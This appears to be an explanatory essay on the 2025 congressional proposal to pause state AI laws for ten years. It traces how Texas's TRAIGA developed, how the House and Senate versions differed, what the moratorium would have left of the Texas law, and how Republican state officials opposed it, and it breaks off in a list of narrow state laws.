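# Texas and other Republican state officials against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

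## The Texas AI law and the House proposal to freeze state laws (to May 2025)

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Republicans had put the provision in a large budget bill under the heading "Moratorium", and Republican officials in Texas and several other states objected to it. The Republican legislature in Texas was about to finish its own AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), the work of Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake. The US House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May (Sullivan 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). The Texas Senate passed TRAIGA by 31 to 0 the next day, and the Texas House gave its final approval on 30 May. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve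 sweeping AI bill* called the law a possible roadmap for other red states but warned that Congress might block its enforcement for a decade.

The moratorium relied on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress sometimes goes further by setting national rules for a whole subject and excluding state ones. The moratorium was unusual because it came with no national rules. Bracy, in *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, quotes Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, who said federal moratoriums are rare and usually cover a narrow technology that the federal government already regulates, such as commercial drones. Tene also saw a tension with the anti-commandeering principle, the constitutional doctrine that Congress may not give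 orders to state legislatures. Hung (2026) later addressed the same problem in a law journal, asking what follows when a federal statute "threatens to erase the space for any local voice".

The budget bill was H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which GovInfo's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) describes as a reconciliation bill with parts from several committees. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" provisions (the rule's term, cited in R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*), those without a real budgetary effect, out of such a bill.

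### Capriglione's first bill

TRAIGA began as a much stricter bill. Capriglione had belonged to a bipartisan working group of state legislators convened by a nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum. By October 2024 the group had over 200 members from more than 45 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). It concentrated on discrimination by AI systems in settings such as housing, employment and health care, and Colorado was the first state to enact a bill of this kind, as Pluribus News reported. Capriglione filed a similar bill in Texas, House Bill 1709, on 23 December 2024. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* reports that he thought it could serve as a model for other Republican lawmakers. In a press release quoted in Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*, he said Texas was being proactive about both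 the challenges and the opportunities of AI.

HB 1709 followed the European Union's AI Act in sorting systems by risk. A system was "high-risk" if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision about, for example, someone's job, education, insurance or finances. *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) describes the duties the bill set. It required developers, distributors and deployers (the firms that put a system to use) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, intended or unintended. Deployers had to assess a system's impact every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Developers had to keep detailed records of their training data and, if necessary, withdraw a model that broke the rules. Consumers could appeal harmful automated decisions. The bill banned some uses, including social scoring, and exempted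 small businesses.

Free-market groups had already attacked the draft. In a letter to legislators published by Texas Policy Research (2024), Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and 23 other signatories called the draft a "blue-state model" like those of California and Colorado. They preferred Utah's lighter framework and argued that compliance costs would hurt small firms and so favor "Big Tech". HB 1709's small-business exemption partly addresses that concern. But Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) that start-ups would still have to prepare for the full burden they would face once they outgrew the exemption.

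Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, went further in Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), calling HB 1709 by far the most aggressive American AI regulation with a serious chance of becoming law, ahead even of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the previous September. Ball's most concrete objection, which Meyer quotes, was that the impact assessments would have companies constantly rewriting their compliance documents, because developers modify frontier language models almost monthly. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that antidiscrimination law already applied to AI and that any broader rules belonged at the federal level.

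Both a critic and a supporter of the bill objected to the phrase "substantial factor". Roberts thought the bill's core definitions were vague and circular. The wording he quotes does not look circular, since the bill separately defined a consequential decision by its effect on a person's access to things like employment or insurance. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, told Meyer that the phrase was too narrow. An earlier draft had covered any "contributing factor", and Scherer said a company could avoid the new wording by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. He also denied that the bill was nearly as broad as the European act.

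HB 1709 never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*. Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, on 14 March 2025. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* attributes the retreat from HB 1709 to lobbying by technology companies and to changed attitudes in Washington after President Trump took office in January.

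Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee, entered the dispute only afterwards. In a statement of 7 April, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he called the original TRAIGA "heavy-handed" and likened it to European regulation. He was investigating the Future of Privacy Forum, which he accused of using federal grants to promote left-wing AI laws. The letter to the forum (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) mentions HB 1709 only in a footnote, as one of several state measures that drew on risk guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statement also claimed that the original bill required "pre-approval testing" before anyone could use AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meyer's account, in which deployers assess their own systems or hire someone to do it.

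Other critics had challenged the forum before Cruz did. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had signed the free-market letter, did so on social media on 24 January, and on 25 February the forum announced that it would stop supporting the working group, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Cruz's public attack therefore cannot explain why Capriglione narrowed the bill, but it shows what Cruz thought of this kind of state law a month before the moratorium appeared.

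### What TRAIGA contains

HB 149 kept little of the earlier bill except its name. It dropped the high-risk category and most duties on private companies, as MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* reported when Capriglione filed it. In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Capriglione said that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, whereas Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from misuse. The Texas House passed the bill by 146 to 3 on 23 April and accepted the Senate's amendments by 121 to 17 in May.

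The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a conservative research institute in Austin, supported HB 149. David Dunmoyer, who directed its technology campaign, testified for the bill, and TPPF's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 out of the Texas House* presented it as a national model. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025).

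The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* mainly prohibits developing or using AI for a short list of purposes, and nearly all of these prohibitions depend on what the developer or user intended.

| Forbidden purpose | Whom the ban binds | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime | Anyone | Development or deployment that "intentionally aims" at this |
| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Anyone | "Sole intent" to do so |
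| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone, with carve-outs for regulated insurers and banks | Intent; a disparate impact is not enough by itself |
| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Anyone | "Sole intent" to do so |
| Sexual text chat that imitates a child | Anyone | Intentional development or distribution |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or infringes rights | State and local government | Intent to assign a score |
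| Identifying people from biometric data or public images without consent | State and local government | That purpose, and gathering that would infringe a legal right |

Under HB 1709, a developer could have been in breach if its hiring tool accidentally screened out older applicants, but under TRAIGA the attorney general must prove that somebody meant to discriminate. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove, because a developer can point to any other genuine purpose.

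The law's main affirmative duty falls on government agencies, which must tell consumers in plain language when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. Health care providers must make a similar disclosure to patients. The law also requires the state's information technology department to collect each agency's evaluation of its use of AI. But an agency need not carry out a new duty in any year in which the legislature has not specifically funded it.

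TRAIGA also amends the state's existing biometric law, which requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose. A photograph on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made it public. The amendments exempt AI developers when they train and build systems, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a particular individual. If a company later uses biometric data from training for another commercial purpose, the existing law's duties and penalties can apply.

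A regulatory sandbox lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without the licenses they would otherwise need. The department running it may not waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions. A council of seven appointees, three of whom the governor chooses, studies AI and advises the legislature, but it cannot issue binding rules. The law also preempts any city or county regulation of AI use.

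Only the attorney general can enforce the law, apart from a limited role for licensing agencies, and individuals cannot sue. Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital rights group, told The Texas Tribune that without private lawsuits such laws often amount to "a lot of nice words". Dunmoyer defended the exclusion of private lawsuits as protection from "a litigious hellscape". After a single complaint through the office's website, the attorney general can formally demand information about a system's training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected this power to expose many private companies to regulatory review, although the law punishes only a few intentional harms.

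Before suing, the attorney general must send written notice and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies avoids the case altogether. Otherwise the civil penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking a written promise to the attorney general;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable;
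- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The Texas Tribune reported a maximum fine of $100,000. In the enrolled law, that figure caps an extra penalty that a licensing agency may impose on a licensee after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action. A defendant can also avoid liability if it finds its own violation through testing, or through internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework. The framework the law names is NIST's profile for generative AI, the same guidance that Cruz had held against HB 1709 in a footnote.

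### The House version of the moratorium

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the moratorium on Sunday 11 May, and the committee advanced it three days later (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records a vote of 29 to 24 on the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium. An amendment from Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, had failed 24 to 29; Inside Global Tech identifies it as an attempt to remove the moratorium.

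The House Budget Committee voted down the whole package by 21 to 16 on 16 May, with Chip Roy of Texas among five Republicans opposed, the American Hospital Association reported. Two days later, at a late Sunday session, the committee approved it while Roy and three others abstained, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of 2025 Budget Reconciliation Omnibus, Reconvened* (2025). Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium in the Rules Committee but failed. The full House voted on the package on 22 May.

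Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* provided that, for ten years after the bill's enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban applied to existing laws as well as new ones, which states could still pass.

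The term "automated decision system" extended the ban well beyond what most people call AI. Under the bill's definition, software built on AI, machine learning, statistical models or data analysis counted if it produced a simple result, for example a score or a recommendation, meant to replace a human decision or materially influence one. A statistical model that a landlord uses to score prospective tenants would fit. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* concluded that states would lose their rules on automated decisions but keep the rest of their general privacy laws, if courts could separate the two. It was less definite about biometric privacy laws such as Illinois's.

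The bill let states keep enforcing any law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline procedures such as permitting and procurement in ways that helped its adoption. Such a law could not impose substantive requirements on AI, for instance on design, data handling or civil liability, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and applied to AI in the same way as to comparable non-AI systems.

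This may have done little to protect generally applicable laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists them among the exceptions, and R Street suggested that an ordinary consumer protection law against deception could still apply to AI. But the bill joined its conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a fraud statute would qualify only if its primary purpose was also to promote AI, and no fraud statute has that purpose. A state's better argument would have been that a general statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. In The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said of privacy law that a favorable reading was reasonable, but that nobody could count on the courts to adopt it.

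A separate exception let states enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it between committee and the House floor, after talks with consumer protection groups. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that it mattered for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). TRAIGA's penalties are civil, so the exception did not cover them.

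The rest of section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The Markup reported doubts that the moratorium could survive the Byrd rule in the Senate. It also reported a suggestion that Republicans might tie the moratorium to this money by arguing that the modernization required limits on state regulation. That connection was weak in the House version, because the money went to a federal department and no state could gain or lose any of it by regulating AI. That changed when the Senate rewrote the provision in June.

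## The Texas objection and the patchwork argument (May and June 2025)

Cruz argued for limits on state AI laws at a Senate hearing on 8 May, three days before House Republicans released their text. In his opening statement, which Lima-Strong (2025) reproduces in *Transcript*, he said that state bills inspired by the Biden administration threatened start-ups, developers and users of AI with "heavy compliance costs", and that the United States had to beat China.

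The patchwork argument is that differing AI laws in fifty states burden developers so much that one national rule, or none, is better. Thierer developed it in much more detail than Cruz did, most fully in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025, after the moratorium had failed (Thierer (2025)).

The argument starts with the cost of compliance. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so one state's rules affect a product sold everywhere. In R Street Institute's guide to the moratorium, Thierer and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law cite two pending bills, one in New York and one in Illinois. Each would require AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. They grant that this may not seem onerous, but say the costs add up quickly, especially for smaller labs. Thierer's testimony adds that states could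 end up with dozens of definitions of "high risk", "substantial factor" and "consequential decision", the terms that had caused trouble in HB 1709.

Trade groups focused on the burden on small firms. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, said that complying with many state regimes on "a paper-thin budget" was a complete barrier to entry. The US Chamber of Commerce expected small businesses to suffer most.

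Thierer also worried about a few large states. If California adopts a strict rule, companies may follow it nationwide, and a state that prefers lighter rules would have no way to try them. He counted almost 50 AI bills pending in California and over 130 in New York. In a one-page summary quoted in GovTech's *Ted Cruz Moves to Stop Texas, Other States From Regulating AI*, Cruz's committee also complained about a single state setting rules for the country. Some Democrats shared the worry. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI law in 2024, endorsed a moratorium.

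These points do not fit together neatly. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they face one strict regime, and the complaint is about who decides, since Texans do not vote for the California legislature. That complaint is fair, but Congress could address it without stopping Texas from penalizing someone who builds a chatbot to encourage suicide. The New York and Illinois bills, as Frazier and Thierer describe them, would require costly duplicate work, but a company could obey both.

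Much of the case for the moratorium also supports a national rule, which the moratorium did not provide. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI individually, IAPP reported. But Europe has its own AI Act. At an IAPP event, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguished efforts to harmonize the rules from a ten-year "free pass". R Street answered that states would keep their general laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products, but this was true only on a generous reading of the House version's badly drafted exceptions.

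The argument about China is harder to assess because it depends on state laws slowing American developers appreciably, and the supporters Cruz's committee quoted gave no estimate of the delay. Cruz pointed to Europe, whose economy matched America's in 1993 and has since fallen far behind. But he attributed the gap to shale as well as technology, so the comparison cannot show how much of it technology rules caused.

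Texas legislators had accepted a version of the patchwork argument. TRAIGA overrides city and county rules on AI, although it replaces them with state rules.

### A thousand bills, far fewer laws

Supporters often cited the number of bills. R Street put it at more than 1,000 in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them state bills. Thierer went further, referring to "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation" in a comment for Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The same article puts the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100.

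Most of the bills failed. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, report roughly 100 new laws in 38 states that year. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144, of which only 28 contained specific mandates for private developers or deployers. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, gives a similar figure of 26. On these counts, fewer than 3% of the bills became laws that put duties on AI companies.

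Researchers who excluded marginal bills also found few laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI, 20 of which passed a legislature or became law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited an IAPP tracker that lists only bills applying generally to private organizations. In July, the tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

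This weakens the claim that companies are struggling with fifty regimes. It weakens Thierer's complaint about large states much less, because one strict law in California is enough to support it. MultiState singles out two new laws from 2025, one in California and one in New York, both of them safety laws for developers of the most advanced models. The New York law is one of the two bills that Frazier and Thierer had used as examples. The moratorium's supporters also could not know in May how many of the pending bills would pass.

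By 27 June, states had passed 22 of the 260 AI measures that Brookings was tracking, and Texas had passed the most, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025).

### The internet tax precedent

Cruz's model was early internet policy. He told the May hearing that Congress had enacted "a 10-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998 to keep state laws from fragmenting e-commerce. Americans for Tax Reform made the same comparison when it backed the Senate version of the AI moratorium.

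The Internet Tax Freedom Act barred states from taxing internet access and from taxing online commerce more heavily than ordinary commerce, but the ban was originally set to end "3 years after the date of the enactment" (Congressional Record, 1998). The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* counts eight extensions before Congress made the ban on access taxes permanent. The ban therefore lasted much longer than ten years, but Congress had to keep renewing it and sometimes changed its terms. In 2004, for example, Congress extended the ban to DSL connections and excluded internet telephone services.

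The Act also exempted any tax on internet access that a state had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before October 1998. Thirteen states initially benefited. In 2016, Texas was one of seven states still collecting such taxes, which raised a combined $563 million a year. The House version of the AI moratorium had no such exemption.

Copying the 1998 clause would not have protected TRAIGA, though, because a law that took effect in January 2026 could not have been "actually enforced" in the summer of 2025. Nor would it have protected Colorado's AI law, which was then due to start in February 2026. Utah's law would have had a good claim to protection. It had applied since May 2024, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), an analysis from the office of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee.

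R Street drew a more modest lesson from 1998, that Congress can block state measures on a new technology without writing a replacement. That lesson holds up better, but the 1998 Act dealt only with taxes, and states could still regulate what online businesses did.

### What would have been left of TRAIGA

GovTech reported in May that the moratorium would make TRAIGA impossible to enforce. Robert Brown, counsel at the law firm Latham & Watkins, thought the same after Abbott signed TRAIGA. He told IAPP that the moratorium was drafted so broadly that "there's really no version of this bill that could survive it."

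That is right about TRAIGA's prohibitions on private companies, but some parts of the law don't regulate AI. Applying the House version of the moratorium to each part of the enrolled law gives a more mixed result.

| Part of TRAIGA | Under the House version | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on building or deploying AI for forbidden purposes | Falls | Regulates AI directly; carries civil penalties only |
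| Notice to patients | Falls | The duty arises only because a provider uses AI |
| Agencies' notice to consumers; bans on government social scoring and biometric identification | Arguable | Unclear whether a state "regulates" AI by instructing its own agencies |
| Evaluations and inventories of agencies' AI systems | Probably survives | Concerns the state's own record-keeping |
| Consent rule for biometric data found online | Probably survives | Applies whether or not a company uses AI |
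| Biometric exemption for AI developers | Survives | Relieves developers of a duty |
| Penalties for reusing biometric training data | Arguable | Singles out AI training, but applies the general law's duties |
| Regulatory sandbox | Probably survives | Exists to help companies test AI, but requires reports |
| Advisory council | Survives | Cannot issue binding rules |
| Override of city and county AI rules | Survives | Removes local rules, as the moratorium would have done anyway |

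Losing TRAIGA's private-sector bans would have mattered less where other laws already covered the conduct. Its discrimination ban covers only conduct that state or federal law already forbids, and its ban on systems made to produce child sexual abuse images refers to existing offenses in the Texas Penal Code. Federal civil rights law and those criminal offenses would have stayed in force, but the Texas attorney general would have lost the power to bring civil cases against developers under the bans and to demand information about a system after a complaint. The loss could have been greater for the bans on AI that encourages suicide or that imitates a child in sexual text chat, because they do not depend on another statute in this way.

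It is hardest to tell whether the moratorium would have blocked the agency duties. Cantwell's analysis concluded that states could still enforce rules for AI they develop themselves, but not rules on how they buy and use commercial AI. On that reading, the notice requirement would lapse for a chatbot that a Texas agency had bought but still apply to one its own staff had written. Texas could reasonably have argued against this reading, because the bill never defined "regulating" and courts may apply a presumption against preemption when a federal statute is ambiguous. That presumption protects the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant to displace them. R Street thought this might narrow the moratorium's reach. The question might not have mattered much for the notices, because an agency could still have chosen to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

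The biometric consent rule looks safer because it covers fingerprint scanners as well as AI systems. A company could still have argued that a rule about face geometry regulates facial recognition, a form of AI.

The sandbox's purpose fits the exception for laws that help people deploy AI. But in the text reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), the exception did not cover laws that impose "documentation" or "other" requirements on AI systems, and sandbox participants must submit a plan for mitigating harm and report on performance every quarter. A court would probably have hesitated to treat conditions in a voluntary scheme as forbidden regulation, although R Street found the bill unclear on such schemes. The sandbox would also have remained useful because it can suspend ordinary licensing rules unrelated to AI.

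So Brown's verdict holds for the parts of TRAIGA that carry penalties, presumably the parts a law firm's clients ask about. Brown also suggested that Texas might have scaled the law back partly to placate federal lawmakers and avoid a complete moratorium. The House proposal is unlikely to have been the reason, because Capriglione had filed the narrow bill eight weeks before the proposal appeared. Capriglione told IAPP that most of the work was done before Congress raised the idea of a moratorium.

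### Capriglione, Paxton and the Texas Public Policy Foundation

Capriglione had also written Texas's general privacy law, which the moratorium might have affected along with TRAIGA. Cantwell's analysis lists Texas among 17 states that would have been unable to enforce people's right to opt out of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health or finances. R Street disagreed and expected general privacy laws to survive, except for any provisions that single out AI.

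Capriglione told IAPP that the federal proposals were both too vague and too proscriptive. He said, for example, that the lack of clarity could keep cities from approving new data centers. The wording of the House version gives this concern some basis, even though a zoning decision concerns a building. The bill made an exception for laws that "streamline" zoning in ways that help AI, and courts sometimes infer from a list of exceptions that Congress meant to allow nothing else. R Street includes this inference among the rules of interpretation that courts would use.

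Capriglione expected "thousands of court cases" whatever the bill's final wording. The number is rhetorical, but R Street also foresaw litigation over "regulating" and "comparable functions", two of the bill's central terms. The prospect of litigation was awkward for supporters because they were promising companies certainty.

Capriglione also doubted that Congress would ever replace the state laws. It had not managed to pass "super complicated, technical things like this for a long time", he said. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the US House who supported the moratorium, blamed the states. He told the House subcommittee that state legislatures felt "creative ownership" of their privacy laws and had therefore obstructed a federal one, IAPP reported, and he wanted a moratorium before the same thing happened with AI. Both explanations could be true, but if Capriglione was right about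 Congress, the moratorium would have left Texans with fewer protections for ten years.

On 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) covered opposition from Capriglione and legislators from Virginia and Utah. Capriglione took his opposition directly to Senator John Cornyn and Cruz's staff, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*. The Texas Tribune reported that by late June Cornyn was concerned about the moratorium's uncertain effect on the Texas law, though he was also unsure that Congress could write AI rules that kept up with the technology.

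Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator from the Dallas suburbs, made child protection her main argument. In late June she posted on social media that Texas would be unable to enforce protections against "deepfake AI child pornography". On 30 June she wrote to Cruz and Cornyn that the state's work on child pornography, privacy, discrimination and Big Tech would be "rendered moot", as The Dallas Express (2025) reported. She also invoked states' rights in the letter. Texas Scorecard's *US Senate Rejects Proposal Deterring States from Regulating AI* quotes her appeal to "let the states lead" in balancing protection against American leadership in AI. Her husband, Attorney General Ken Paxton, would enforce TRAIGA, and he was then challenging Cornyn for the Senate seat.

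Paxton's claim about child pornography is too broad when applied to the House version. The exception for criminal penalties would have let Texas prosecutors keep charging people who made or shared such images, but civil provisions, including TRAIGA's own, were at risk. According to Cantwell's analysis, criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes generally would also survive, but victims would lose their right to sue. Paxton's claim about discrimination was better supported, and her claim about privacy partly so. She was writing, however, about the Senate's later text. Cruz's committee said that text would leave technology-neutral laws on child sexual abuse material alone, but this was little help to Texas, whose new laws named AI.

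The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) wanted to change the moratorium but raised no objection in principle to federal preemption. In May 2025, its *state AI policy preemption* warned that California and Colorado were overburdening the industry with regulation, to China's advantage. TPPF objected that the text "as currently written" would also override states like Texas, whose approach it considered close to the White House's. It asked for "a more tailored approach" that would spare those states and still restrain California.

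The paper has no named author, so its position on the moratorium is TPPF's and not necessarily Dunmoyer's. His comments to The Texas Tribune that May were about HB 149 itself, which he said "seeks an environment of compliance rather than punishment".

TPPF's request would be hard to write into law. Congress could hardly tell courts to enforce the AI laws of states that agreed with President Trump and strike down the rest, so a tailored moratorium would have to distinguish between kinds of rules. Cochrane, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, wanted limits aimed at high-risk bills modeled on those in California and Colorado. Thierer was more specific in his September testimony. He proposed preempting state rules for frontier models and state requirements for audits and impact assessments for bias, while letting states police harmful uses through generally applicable laws. His proposal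 would have preempted HB 1709's annual assessments. TRAIGA would have fared much better because it requires no audits or assessments from private companies, but it is still a law written specifically for AI, and some of its bans apply to developers as well as users.

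## The Senate version, the Republican revolt and the 99–1 vote (June to 1 July 2025)

The House version was unlikely to survive in the Senate as written. A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so it would probably have broken the Byrd rule. Outside a reconciliation bill, the moratorium would have needed 60 votes, and Republicans held only 53 seats. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal grants, as Inside Privacy explains.

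His committee published its text on 5 June, Reason reported. The text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which provides about $42.45 billion in federal grants to states for internet access. A state that wanted any of the new money had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years, which the bill now called a "temporary pause". A state could keep enforcing its laws by declining the money, so the Senate version did not by itself preempt any of them.

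### Which money was at stake

Cruz said that states risked only a share of the new $500 million. Democrats on his committee said the text endangered all of BEAD and would force states to choose between broadband funding and AI regulation. Swift and Whitford (2025) reported both readings in *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement* on 26 June, the day after Cruz released a revised text.

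The last draft, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) as amendment 2602, contains support for each side. Cruz was right that the pause applied only to states that had been awarded some of the new $500 million. But if a state took some of that money and then broke the pause, another clause let the federal official in charge of BEAD "deobligate grant funds awarded" to it, which means canceling the government's commitment to pay them. The clause did not limit this penalty to the new money, so a state that accepted $10 million could in principle have lost a broadband grant a hundred times larger.

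The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had asked the committee to make clear that only the $500 million could be affected, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. On 27 June she ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to that sum, as Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reported. The deobligation clause in amendment 2602, which Cruz brought to the floor three days later, still had no such limit.

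Cantwell's charge that the bill held $42 billion "hostage" was therefore too strong for states willing to decline the new money, but it was a fair warning to states thinking of taking it. Many were also anxious about BEAD because new Commerce Department guidance, issued on 6 June, had delayed their broadband projects. Cantwell called the guidance and the moratorium together a "one-two punch", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

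### What Texas would have had to decide

Texas's BEAD allotment was $3.3 billion, nearly 8% of the program. The same share of the $500 million fund would be about $39 million. This figure is only illustrative, because amendment 2602 did not specify each state's share and set aside $25 million of the fund for negotiating bulk discounts on AI infrastructure.

The TRAIGA bans that apply to private companies would have become unenforceable only if Texas took the money. For about $39 million, the state would have given up enforcing them for ten years, and it would have risked its $3.3 billion if the attorney general enforced them anyway. On these figures, Texas would have lost little by refusing, so the Senate version threatened TRAIGA much less than the House version had.

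Governor Abbott was more cautious about federal money. In his 22 June statement on signing TRAIGA, quoted in GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*, he said he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would say. He instructed executive agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised" if federal law did prohibit states from enforcing AI rules.

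The instruction does not quite fit either version. The House version prohibited enforcement without putting state funding at risk, while the Senate version put funding at risk but prohibited enforcement only once Texas accepted the money. Still, the instruction suggests that Abbott would have given up enforcing TRAIGA to avoid losing a large grant. He might not have been able to ensure this, because Texans elect their attorney general separately and Ken Paxton, who would enforce the law, did not take orders from the governor.

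The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the funding condition would stop conservative states from regulating AI but not California, the state the moratorium's supporters complained about most. Tutor (2025), in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, pointed out that California, with a $325 billion budget, could afford to forgo BEAD funding and go on regulating. A small state with a $4 billion budget could not, and such states are often Republican.

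This is a good argument if all of a state's BEAD money was at stake, as Tutor assumed. Barry Usher, a Republican state senator from Montana, told the press that his state could not bring internet access to everyone without the money. The argument is much weaker if a state could decline the new fund and keep its existing grant, because Montana's share of $500 million would have been small too. Even then, California was always the state least likely to give up its AI laws for a few tens of millions of dollars, so the Senate version was a poor way to stop California from setting rules for the country.

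### Republican officials in other states

State officials had opposed the moratorium since the House version. In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, coordinated a similar letter from 260 state legislators, also from both parties.

The same group hosted an online press conference on 26 June for eight Republican legislators from Utah, Tennessee, Wisconsin, South Carolina, Montana and Ohio, but none from Texas. Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had spent five years at Google, called ten years "a lifetime in technology". Brandon Guffey of South Carolina, whose son killed himself at 17 after being blackmailed on Instagram, said children would die if states could not act. Pluribus News reported that if the moratorium passed, he planned to pass AI rules "just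 to challenge it in court".

The next day, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the provision, in a letter that Abbott did not sign. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the effort. The governors praised the rest of the budget bill and shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but said the country should not sacrifice people's safety to achieve it.

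The letter never mentions BEAD and describes the provision as a flat ban that would stop state protections from taking effect for ten years. That description fit the House version, but by 27 June the text bound only states that took BEAD money. The governors may have thought the difference unimportant in practice, as did the legislators at the press conference, who said state budgets depended so heavily on federal money that the condition would work as a ban.

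The laws these officials defended were mostly narrow:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects artists from AI imitations of their voices made without consent.
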